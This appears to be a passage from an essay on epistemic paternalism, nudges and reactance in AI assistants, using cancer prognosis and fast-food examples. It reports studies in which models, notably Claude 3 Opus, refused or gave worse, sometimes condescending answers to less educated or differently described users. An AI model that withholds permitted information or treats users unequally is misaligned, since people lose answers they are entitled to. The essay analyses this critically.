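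In *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, Croce (2020) argues that it is hard to separate adults who can direct their own inquiry from those who cannot. A professor might let a gifted mathematics student work on a problem without revealing that someone solved it long ago, because the student cannot yet judge how much he would learn from trying. Croce defends epistemic paternalism only for a limited range of intellectual projects. This defense might cover an AI tutor that holds back a thesis statement, but it does much less to justify withholding a test result from a patient, who may need it for reasons unrelated to learning.

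Goldman thought anyone who interferes in this way should be an expert. In his earlier paper, Croce answers that expertise is not enough, since a great mathematician who ignores her student's needs may blurt out the solution and ruin the exercise. An assistant can have the same weakness if it knows a lot about a disease but almost nothing about the person asking.

### What an assistant does to information

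Suppose a woman asks about the side effects of a new blood pressure drug, and the leaflet lists forty. The assistant has to choose which to mention and which to put first. Even if it copied the whole leaflet, it would leave out the trial reports behind it. If every such choice counted as interference, nobody could answer a question without being paternalistic. Jackson therefore suggests that interference must be intentional and significant to count as paternalism.

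| What the assistant does | Example | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Selects | It mentions the six most common or dangerous effects. | No, if it chooses by relevance and gives the rest on request |
| Orders | It puts the dangerous effects first because readers overlook them lower down. | Possibly, if the order strongly affects what she concludes |
| Summarizes | It says that most people tolerate the drug well. | No, if the summary is representative |
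| Hedges | It says the risks are unclear when the trials are clear. | Yes, if it does so to stop her misreading them |
| Adds a warning | It tells her not to stop taking the drug suddenly. | Rarely, unless she has said that she doesn't want such advice |
| Omits | It leaves out headaches so that she won't blame the drug for ordinary ones. | Yes |
| Refuses | It tells her only to ask a pharmacist. | Yes, if it could answer but expects her to misunderstand |

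These answers assume that nobody has consulted her, and they also depend on the assistant's purpose. If it omits headaches as a risk only to spare her worry, it is acting for her comfort, which is ordinary paternalism. An assistant that doesn't know the risks and says so is not withholding anything.

*Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* offers a useful test for selection, which is whether people get a representative summary and can easily find the rest. The test leaves some gray areas, such as a finding that appears only in a footnote. An assistant can meet the test fairly easily, because the woman can ask for the full list. But according to *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a search engine gives users several sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer. Chatbot users may feel they understand the subject while losing the means to check what they have read.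 A chatbot's omissions can therefore do more harm than a gap in one of ten search results.

Researchers cannot identify epistemic paternalism from wording alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, counts "I'd recommend checking with a doctor" as a sign of humility about what the AI knows. That is a fair description when the assistant lacks the facts, but an assistant that has them may be using the same sentence to withhold them.

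Withholding information is paternalistic when it is meant to protect the user, but not when it is meant to protect other people, as when an assistant refuses to explain how to build a bomb. One rule can serve both purposes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that no idea is off limits as long as the model does not cause significant harm to the user or to others, and only the exception for harm to the user is paternalistic. A refusal to state the lethal dose of a painkiller could fall under either exception. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about a user who wants to explore the theory that the earth is flat. A company might steer him away from it for the sake of his own beliefs or to protect public debate, and only the first motive would be paternalistic.

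### An adult asks for survival rates

A man of 58 has just learned that he has cancer. He gives an assistant the type and stage and asks for the survival rates. Suppose half of patients at his stage die within 14 months, and 20% live for at least five years. (These figures are invented.)

A full answer gives both numbers and explains that 14 months is a midpoint, not a deadline, that the data come from people who began treatment years ago, and that age and general health make a difference. He asked for this information, so giving it does not interfere with him, but it may still hurt him. Bullock cites evidence that informed patients sometimes suffer more anxiety and pain than uninformed ones.

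Some doctors have withheld such figures for this kind of reason. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould described his own case in *The Median Isn't the Message* (1985). When he learned that he had a rare abdominal cancer, he asked his doctor what to read, and she told him the literature contained nothing worth reading. He went to a library and found that half of patients died within eight months. After the first shock, he realized that some of the other half lived much longer and that he had good reason to hope he would be one of them. He lived another twenty years. Gould knew far more statistics than most patients, but an assistant can explain a median to them. Under the burden-of-proof condition, a company that wants to withhold the number has to show that withholding it works better than explaining it.

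The assistant could first ask whether he wants figures or a general picture. This consults him, so it falls outside Ahlstrom-Vij's definition. Jackson would also require consent, because someone who asks what a person wants and then ignores the answer has still interfered. But if the assistant asks only when the prognosis is poor, patients will soon learn that "Are you sure you want the numbers?" means bad news. Asking after every serious diagnosis would avoid this, though a patient who has already written that he wants the figures without any cushioning needn't be asked.

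A softened answer might say that outcomes vary and that many people live longer than average. That is true of nearly every disease, so it tells him very little. Softening the answer is epistemic paternalism if the aim is to stop him from treating 14 months as a deadline, and ordinary paternalism if the aim is to spare him fear. Either way, he may need the figure for a decision he hasn't mentioned, such as whether to sell his business or accept a treatment that would make him ill for half a year. *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* calls such side effects "epistemic spillovers". Information withheld to improve someone's beliefs on one question may also bear on another.

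A referral sends him to his oncologist, who has seen his scans and can tell him more about his own prospects than he could learn from an average. The AI takes nothing away from him by adding the referral to the figures, but if it gives only the referral, he has to wait for the figures, perhaps for two weeks. He waits just as long if the company withholds the figures only because it fears a lawsuit, but in that case it is not being paternalistic.

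It would be best for the assistant to give the man the full answer or, if his wishes are unclear, to ask one question and then tell him whatever he asks for. Ahlstrom-Vij's own condition, that everyone probably benefit, counts against softening by default because some patients have plans that depend on the survival figures. The man also asked to know, unlike Daphne, who asked not to. If he had asked only what to eat during chemotherapy, the assistant should not have volunteered the figures.

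### Whether the answer depends on who asks

Researchers can test for unequal treatment by asking a model the same question while changing only what the user says about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

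| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native English speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Only Claude withheld more from these users. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. In one, it said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also refused to answer some users' questions about anatomy, women's health and nuclear power, though it answered the same questions correctly for others. All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for less educated users.

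Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model less likely to answer people it might mislead. If so, it learned something like epistemic paternalism without anyone choosing it. Jackson's definition might not cover this, because nobody intended the interference, but the user still goes without the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that the invented biographies were exaggerated. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models date from 2024 and companies have long since replaced them.

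Later experiments suggest that the general problem has continued. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked six models factual questions after a sentence describing the user as, for example, a graduate student or a conspiracy theorist. They found that these descriptions could affect whether the models answered correctly. They argue that an assistant may adapt its wording to the person but should not change the facts.

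In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers asked political questions on behalf of invented users. The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race and 13 with the user's ideology. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model, refused white users most often, at 22%. Unequal withholding therefore does not always affect the groups people expect, which makes it hard for a company to correct by guesswork.

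Users with weaker English can also get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English and gave 5,000 versions to 34 models. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the user's English, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The effect is small, and the scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters. But the people affected may be using the assistant because their English is weak.

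*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compared 450 answers to mental health questions. When a gay man asked how to cope with depression caused by chronic pain, the answer made assumptions about gay men's experiences, although he had mentioned nothing about himself beyond being gay. Answers to users who said they were straight barely mentioned it. As far as we know, the model left nothing out of the gay man's answer, but part of it addressed a question he had not asked.

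These experiments graded answers without studying users, so they show that accuracy can suffer but not whether users notice or trust the assistant less. A user who sees only one answer has little chance of noticing the loss of accuracy.

### Omissions that users cannot see

Any answer leaves out most of what is true, and people misread some true statements, so there is a good case for choosing carefully what to say. Bernal and Axtell describe an argument by the philosopher Stephen John that informing someone well requires selecting information to suit their needs and limitations. A doctor who reads out every possible complication in alphabetical order is open with the patient but does not inform him well.

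Users cannot object to an omission they don't know about. A man can dispute an assistant's advice to eat less salt, but not its decision to leave out a treatment because it predicts he would misjudge the risks. Courts handle this better. Jurors don't know what evidence the judge excluded, but the lawyers on both sides usually do, and they can dispute the ruling and appeal. Someone asking a chatbot about his cancer has no one to do this for him.

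Disclosure answers much of this objection. If the assistant says that it has left out the survival figures and offers to provide them, the user can get them within seconds by asking. Disclosure is also a practical way to handle the forty side effects, since the assistant can name six and mention that there are more.

However, an assistant cannot list everything it has left out, so someone has to decide which omissions are worth mentioning, and that decision can be mistaken in the same way as the decision to omit. Disclosure can also defeat the purpose of withholding. A patient who reads "I have left out some effects that you might imagine you have" will probably start imagining them. If the assistant still refuses when he asks about them, he learns only that he should look elsewhere, which helps if he can get to a library or reach a doctor.

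The reason an assistant gives for withholding an answer can also be misleading. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful requests and sorted the refusals by whether the model said it was unable to help, cited a policy, called the request wrong, or gave no reason. Most models appealed mainly to ethics. Because the requests were harmful, the figures don't show how often models withhold things for a user's own good, but the categories are useful here. A user who is told that a policy forbids an answer knows that someone made a rule and can complain about it, while one who is told that the assistant is unable to answer will probably give up. Claude 3 Opus told the villager that it could not give a confident answer, although it answered the same kinds of question for other people.

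No single user could have discovered that, because it requires comparing two answers. Companies could let outside researchers run such comparisons regularly and publish the results, along with the rules on what their assistants leave out. This would expose a model that gives less information to less educated people, but the man with cancer still wouldn't know what was missing from his own answer, so he would still need an assistant that gives him the figures when he asks.

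## Nudges and defaults built into assistants

An assistant that gives a cancer patient every figure he asks for still has to choose how to word its answer. It can say that half of patients at his stage die within 14 months, or that half live longer than that. Both statements are true, but they may lead him to different decisions about treatment, so the choice of wording is a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, also require that a nudge leave people's economic incentives much as they were, as Dung (2025) notes in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*.

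### Better off by their own judgment

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Thaler and Sunstein imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She has to put them in some order, and could choose the one she thinks would make her customers best off, choose at random, or try to make everyone as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein admit that the first option is paternalistic, but they doubt that anyone would recommend the others. They call the policy libertarian because customers can still take whatever they like.

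The director still needs to know what "best off" means. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein explains that this clause limits what a paternalist may aim at. He accepts the charge of paternalism and does not use the clause to escape it. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver.

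The clause is therefore mainly an answer to the elitism charge. A director who loves salad cannot justify putting it first by saying that people who eat salad lead finer lives, because her customers have to agree that they are better off.

This test is easy to apply when people already have a goal. Sunstein describes a man with heart disease who forgets his pills and is glad of his doctor's text messages, and a smoker who wants to quit and does so after seeing graphic warnings. The test is much harder to apply when the way options are presented creates the preference. Sunstein's example is Mary, who starts out in a cheap health plan with limited coverage because that is the default, likes it, and does not want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that instead. Both defaults pass the test, so it gives no basis for choosing between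 them.

Like Mary, the burger customer may be content with either meal. Someone else then has to decide which one to suggest, and the designers' tastes can influence the choice again. Sunstein proposes investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people pick when they must choose actively. But investigating welfare requires a theory of welfare, which reopens the dispute over lists, and copying what most informed people pick gives the minority a default that suits somebody else. The test does at least exclude nudges whose results people dislike, so the director fails it if the customers hate the salad.

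Sugden (2017), who would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, thinks the test excludes less than it seems to. *Better off, as judged by themselves* discusses a patient who agrees to an operation because his doctor stressed what he would lose without it. Shortly before surgery, the patient might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on the context, the doctor cannot use it to decide which context to put him in. An assistant that influenced a user's choice can also influence how the user judges it afterward, for example by asking, "Don't you feel better after the smaller meal?"

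People may also deny that they made a mistake. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) lists reasons a cafeteria customer might give for choosing cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist it, that she will eat better when she is older, or that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her. Only the customer who says she can't resist is admitting a mistake by her own standards, and Sugden guesses that such admissions are fairly uncommon.

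Sunstein disagreed with Sugden and surveyed about 200 people, 70% of whom said they had some problem with self-control. Sugden replied that the question covered even small problems and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users. But the gamblers who most need such a button may be the least likely to press it, so the low figure doesn't show that few people want help.

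Critics also complain that the public cannot correct the people who design nudges. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) quotes the argument that technocrats who get no comments from ordinary people have no systematic way to detect their own errors. An assistant could do better than a cafeteria here because its users can reply, but they can object only to nudges they notice.

### From the counter to the conversation

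Most of the nudges open to an assistant have some counterpart in a cafeteria, but they work differently in a conversation.

| Nudge | What an assistant might do | Difference from a cafeteria layout |
|---|---|---|
| Default | It puts the smaller meal in the basket when the user asks for "a burger meal". | It can set a different default for each user. |
| Order | It names a salad bar first when he asks where to eat. | It may name only three places, while a counter shows every dish. |
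| Framing | It says that the smaller meal saves two dollars, or 500 calories. | If one wording fails, it can try the other tomorrow. |
| Timing | It suggests lighter food just after he has complained of feeling sluggish. | A counter influences only people who have come to eat. |
| Follow-up question | It asks, "Are you sure about the large fries?" | He can walk past a dish, but a question seems to require an answer. |
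| Reminder | It says, "You wanted to cut down on fries." | It can quote what he said in January and repeat it at every meal. |
| Personal tailoring | It uses whichever of these methods has worked on him before. | No two users need see the same arrangement. |

Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same counter, so a customer who wonders why the fruit is at the front can discuss it with the next person in line. A chatbot user sees only his own conversation, where the chatbot's question about fries looks like ordinary good service.

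Social media feeds already arrange choices separately for each person. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills, 2022) argues that responsibility for such systems stays with the humans who program them. One of its examples is Facebook's News Feed, which picks around 300 of about 1,500 posts a day for a user. A chatbot's programmers may not know that a nudge exists, because training on users' ratings could teach a model to end its replies with questions that keep people talking. Still, only the company is in a position to look for such habits and remove them.

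Calboli and Engelen argue that personalization by AI could make nudges more respectful of people's own ends, by identifying what each person prefers and matching the technique to what each person responds to. An assistant's designers should treat these two kinds of knowledge differently. Knowing that a man wants to lose weight helps an assistant serve his goal, but knowing that he always gives in to the third question would be equally useful for serving that goal or for selling him a larger meal.

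Tailoring could also make nudges stronger. Suppose half of customers care about price and half about health. Mentioning the right reason makes 6 more in every 100 choose the smaller meal, and the wrong reason has no effect. A sign that gives one reason would then change 3 orders in 100, while an assistant that gives each customer the right reason would change 6. Results from cafeterias and mailed letters may therefore understate how much an assistant can influence choices.

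### How large the effects are

Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had been nudged and one who had not, the first would show more of the desired behavior about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nudges did nothing.

That average is too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Small studies reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, so if they report much bigger effects than large studies do, some small studies with weak results are probably missing. Mertens and colleagues found moderate bias of this kind and, according to Dung, corrected the average to 0.31. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias to be severe.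 They combined many statistical models of the bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best, and obtained 0.04. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge or area | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
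| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Food (all types) | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The corrected data fit an average of zero about as well as a small positive average, so they don't show that nudges fail in general. The evidence against an average effect is strong for information nudges and fairly strong for assistance nudges. It is undecided for structure nudges, the category that matters most to an assistant that fills baskets. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, a separate analysis, put the effect of defaults at 0.58, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00.

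An average near zero can also hide large effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the model Maier and colleagues used implies a standard deviation of about 0.3, a wide spread around its average. If true effects follow a normal curve with that average and spread, about 30% of nudges have an effect above 0.2, and about 21% backfire by at least that much. The article argues that this many are unlikely to backfire, since 91% of the results in the data are positive. It suggests that most nudges may do a little good and a few may do a lot. Looking only at positive results and correcting for bias, it finds an average of 0.37. A company can't expect that much from a new nudge, because it doesn't know beforehand whether the nudge will work.

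Some of the largest effects come from how researchers measured them. The most extreme in the collection, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their plates, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and this inflated the standardized effect. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80, which is still large. Whether serving people more food counts as a nudge is debatable.

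DellaVigna and Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the full record of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that across 126 trials with 23 million people, the units' nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, a 33% increase.

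DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples. Dung reports that the nudge units' trials averaged about 10,000 participants and could detect effects as small as 0.8 points, while the academic studies averaged 484 participants and could detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. A small study of a nudge that has a 1.4-point effect will usually find no significant result and may never be published. If it does find one, chance has made the effect look several times larger than it is.

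An effect of 1.4 percentage points would change about 3 of the 200 lunches a customer might order in a year. Across 100 million customers, it would change 280 million lunches. A nudge can therefore matter a great deal to public health or to a restaurant chain while doing almost nothing for each person who receives it.

None of these figures come from nudges delivered by a language model. The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that a chatbot's framing of a quarrel can change what people intend to do, at least for a few minutes. Work on tailoring is also advancing. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Dawn that watched 12 people use their computers for at least four days, inferred their motives, and proposed ways to help them. For a student who uses AI for her coursework but seems to love learning, such an agent might protect study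 time in her calendar. Participants rated proposals based on these inferences as better at meeting their underlying needs than other proposals, and as equally useful right away. The experiment was small and measured participants' opinions of the proposals, not changes in their behavior, but it suggests that an assistant could soon know enough about a user to choose his nudges individually.

### Sunstein's choice engines

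Sunstein (2024) wants AI to do something similar for consumers. *Brave New World?* defines a "choice engine" as a tool that asks people about themselves and their preferences and then recommends what to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and weighs under three pounds, and get a short list. An engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. It might show that a car costing $800 more today would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years, and rank the options as "Good", "Better" and "Best".

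His main argument is that nudges aimed at everyone often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it, who may only feel ashamed. In a study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average participant would have paid about a dollar not to see them. So a nudge can improve average behavior and still leave people worse off overall. An engine could instead give each person only the help that suits them.

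In Sunstein's account, a moderately paternalistic choice engine might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require several clicks before accepting a bad option, and a highly paternalistic one might block the option. He generally favors leaving people free to choose because their tastes differ so much.

Fuel savings are a convenient example because nearly everyone prefers to have more money later, and the engine can calculate the savings in dollars. Learning and friendship have no such common measure. An engine that ranked a lonely man's evenings as "Good", "Better" and "Best" would first need a way to compare the value of an hour at choir with that of an hour of chat.

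Sunstein warns that engines may know too little about individuals, may have biases of their own, and may serve designers who want people's money or time. To illustrate the last danger, he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating consumers into buying an expensive car. It gave ten techniques, including false urgency and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. He wants governments to adapt consumer protection law to AI, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse than another option in every way.

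He developed the proposal further in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and in *Liberal AI* (2026), which argues that choice engines can respect both dignity and autonomy but adds that illiberal AI already exists. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine comes from its working well. An engine with better knowledge of people's affairs than they have would undercut Mill's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own affairs best. A person who accepts the option marked "Best" every day may also lose the habit of asking why it is best.

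### Nudges that bypass reasoning

In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that a nudge that exploits flaws in people's decision-making reduces their control over their own deliberation, even if it leaves every option open. An assistant that tells the burger customer the smaller meal has 500 fewer calories lets him consider whether he cares, while one that fills the basket in advance relies on him not bothering to change it. Hausman and Welch do not object to information and rational persuasion, so their argument applies to only some of what Thaler and Sunstein call nudges.

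One reply is that a company can disclose its nudges. The assistant could say, "I've put in the smaller meal because you wanted to cut down." *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge does not depend on whether they know about it. Companies therefore can't argue that nudges need secrecy to work. But this also means disclosure does little to help people resist, so it gives them grounds to complain more than it restores their control. More reassuringly, the review reports that susceptibility depends on whether people already wanted the option.

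Defenders of nudging also stress that opting out is easy, since the customer can restore his large fries with one tap. But defaults work partly because people don't make that tap, so keeping the default is weak evidence of agreement. A company could measure the default's effect by asking some users to choose with no meal preselected. If 30% of them pick the smaller meal, and 70% of other users keep it when it is the default, then the default changes what about 40 in every 100 people order.

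Dung argues that the small effects found in recent studies make nudges harder to justify, even if they suggest that people resist nudges. A hidden nudge is just as hidden whether it changes one order in ten or one in a hundred, so weakening it reduces the benefit more than the moral objection.

Some critics prefer "boosts", which improve people's ability to decide for themselves. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, gives the example of teaching people how to choose better at restaurants. He notes that many people find it hard to tell boosts from educational nudges such as warning labels, though advocates say boosts build general skills. An assistant could teach the burger customer to estimate calories, which he could then do in any restaurant without help. This meets Hausman and Welch's objection better than disclosure or an easy exit does, but it takes time, and a customer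 in a hurry may not want to be taught. Sunstein thinks we should also respect people's wish not to choose, as when someone tells an assistant to pick for him.

### Offering, encouraging and nudging at lunch

The cafeteria argument depends on the premise that no arrangement is neutral. This holds when a user asks, "What's good for lunch near here?", because the assistant has to name some place first. But when he has ordered a double cheeseburger, large fries and a cola, he has set the default himself, and an assistant that fills the basket with something else is making a choice it could have avoided.

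Suppose a user is in a meeting and taps "confirm" without reading. If the assistant has offered the smaller meal or encouraged him to take it, he still gets what he ordered. If it has changed the basket, he gets the smaller meal. Only this last approach, the nudge, changes what he gets when he isn't paying attention. That may make it more effective, and it is also why Hausman and Welch's objection applies to it most clearly.

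When he does pay attention, encouragement takes the most effort, because he has to read an argument and perhaps answer it. People who feel pressed also sometimes resist, which psychologists call reactance. He can decline an offer in a second. An offer still influences him, since the assistant must decide whether to mention the lower price or the calories, but it can mention both.

This ranking can reverse if the user agreed in advance to have his basket changed. Changing it then carries out his own plan, and arguing with him about fat every lunchtime would be more of a nuisance.

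### When a nudge would be acceptable

People who favor deference could accept nudges where the user has not yet made a choice. If he asks for somewhere to eat, they would want the assistant to sort the answers by a rule he can see and change, such as distance or price. They would also let him set his own defaults and reminders and switch them off permanently. They would not let the assistant alter an order he had already given.

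Someone who wants AI to promote the user's long-term good could go further and have the assistant preselect the smaller meal for a man who has said he wants to lose weight, provided that it tells him. Because average effects can be as small as 1.4 points, the company should test whether the nudge helps. It should compare users who get the nudge with similar users who don't, follow both groups for months in case the nudged users buy fries elsewhere, and drop the nudge if it does no good.

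For those who accept objective goods but deny that they give anyone a license to impose them, a nudge needs more than effectiveness to be justified. The company would also need to know that the smaller meal suits this man, and to have some standing to concern itself with his diet. A burger chain that earns more from large meals would have trouble claiming such standing if its assistant encouraged him to order more, however kindly. Laukkonen and colleagues warn in particular about systems that push users toward a narrow set of values through hidden assumptions and then justify the nudges as benevolent.

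Suppose a user who has never mentioned his weight asks only for "something quick", and the assistant lists a soup bar above an equally close burger place because soup is healthier. The positions would probably divide over this ranking. A defender of deference would object that the user asked for speed. A defender of long-term good would allow the ranking if a trial showed that such users ended up healthier. Someone who separates what is good for the user from what the assistant may promote might allow it too, since the user has no right to see burgers first, but would want the assistant to explain why the soup bar is at the top.

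## How people respond to advice they did not ask for

A user who asks for "something quick" and sees a soup bar at the top of the list may never notice that the assistant is steering him. If it tells him not to eat burgers, he notices at once, and he may order one partly out of defiance. This reaction, called reactance, gives companies a practical reason to care how their assistants bring up goods users have not asked for.

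### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. It describes a sequence of four steps, which the burger customer can illustrate:

1. He believes that he is free to choose his own lunch. A passenger on a flight that serves only one meal has no such belief, so a remark about the menu takes nothing from him.
2. The assistant threatens that freedom by saying "You should not eat that." The more he cares about the freedom and the more forceful the threat, the stronger his reaction.
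3. He gets annoyed and thinks of counterarguments, such as that one burger never killed anyone.
4. He tries to restore his freedom, most directly by ordering the burger. He may also urge a colleague to order one, or decide that the assistant is stupid. The burger may even look better to him than it did before.

According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. In 2005, Dillard and Shen measured it by giving people health advice in a forceful or a mild version and then asking about the message and their reactions to it. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial that reused their questions, lists four statements about threat, including "The message tried to pressure me", and four about feeling irritated, annoyed,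 aggravated or angry. Dillard and Shen also examined people's negative thoughts about the message and concluded that these are so intertwined with anger that researchers should treat both as signs of a single state. Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis, which found that a perceived threat to freedom precedes the mixture of anger and hostile thoughts.

Forceful wording reliably makes people feel threatened, but a more recent meta-analysis described by PsyPost found that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. A company therefore can't expect to solve the problem by deleting every "must" and "should". People also differ in how they take advice. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* quotes an item from a common questionnaire, "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion". Someone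 who strongly agrees with it may resent even a single mention of a smaller meal.

### Advice between people

Advice can annoy people without threatening their freedom, because it can imply that they are not coping. In *Unasked-for support and unsolicited advice* (1999), Smith and Goodnow asked 122 adults about 35 situations in which they might receive unrequested help with matters such as health and money. Young, middle-aged and old participants all found such help more unpleasant than pleasant, mainly because it implied incompetence.

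How people respond to unrequested advice depends largely on what they wanted. Someone who complains about a boring job may want sympathy, and advice can sound like criticism. Feng and Magen (2016), in *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, asked students and members of the public what they would say to a friend with that complaint. Participants gave advice straight away in about 70% of cases, and more often to closer friends. Yet the research that Feng and Magen review suggests that premature advice can damage a relationship and make the person less likely to seek support again. If the lonely man tells his chatbot that he had a bad day and it immediately mentions the choir, he may stop confiding in it.

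Closeness to the adviser makes people more receptive. In one earlier study that Feng and Magen cite, closeness mattered more than the adviser's expertise or the seriousness of the problem. But Landis, Fisher and Menges (2022) found that employees discount unrequested advice even from a close friend at work. These findings are compatible, since people may listen to friends more than to strangers and still listen less to a friend when they did not ask for the advice.

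Landis and colleagues explain the discount by the motives people attribute to the adviser. Someone who asks for advice knows why it is being given, but someone who didn't ask may suspect that the adviser wants to show off or take control. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Landis and Fisher recommend making clear that the advice is meant to help, for example by admitting to a similar mistake. An AI has no such mistakes to admit, and its user may reasonably wonder what the company gains. A companion chatbot that suggests an evening out may be more believable than one that suggests a longer chat, because an evening out means the user spends less time on the company's product.

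Asking permission helps in some cases. In *Advise with Permission?*, Van Swol, MacGeorge and Prahl compared advice that people had agreed to hear, volunteered advice, and advice given after they had declined it. People rated the last kind lowest and were least inclined to follow it. In the first of two studies, permission made people more willing to follow advice than when it was volunteered, but only on a highly personal task. These results suggest that a chatbot has more reason to ask before discussing a man's loneliness than before mentioning a cheaper meal, and good reason to drop either subject if he says no.

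*The Preference for Unsolicited Advice* (Tian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that people prefer unrequested advice when they have to choose between self-interest and morality. One possible reason is that asking for advice can reveal temptation, as when someone asks whether to keep money they found on the street.

### Reminding people that they can refuse

If a threat to freedom causes reactance, reminding people of their freedom should reduce it. Researchers have tested this by adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to requests, such as asking a stranger for bus fare. A 2013 review of 42 studies found that the phrase doubled the chance of a yes, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*.

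Later work gives much less reason for confidence. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, about the same as the uncorrected average for nudges. But in the only seven studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.11, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.40. The paper also estimated that only 6% of all experiments on the technique, including unpublished ones, would find a significant effect, compared with about 5% by chance if the phrase did nothing.

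The effect was stronger face to face than in other settings, so it may be weaker for a chatbot. Most of the requests also benefited someone else, so the results may not apply to advice about personal choices, such as what to eat for lunch. An assistant still has a good reason to say that the choice is the user's, because it is true. But a company that adds the phrase to make people comply is using a reminder of their freedom to influence their choices.

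### Three replies to a burger order

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested how people react when a chatbot criticizes their plans. They recruited 158 people in the United States and gave each of them two imagined situations, one about their own life (diet, sleep or money) and one about society (air travel, water use or voting). In the diet scenario, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now intended to have a large fast-food meal. They told the chatbot their plan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply in one of three styles:

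- The direct chatbot, which 51 people used, gave commands such as "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke."
- The polite chatbot, which 55 people used, asked whether they had considered something like vegetables and whole grains.
- The "verbal leakage" chatbot, which 52 people used, seemed to let its disapproval slip, hesitated and then corrected itself. In one reply it called the meal "something, eh, less nutritious" before suggesting a wrap.

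Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales and described in their own words how the reply had affected their plans.

| Response | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
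| Said the reply had no effect on their plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

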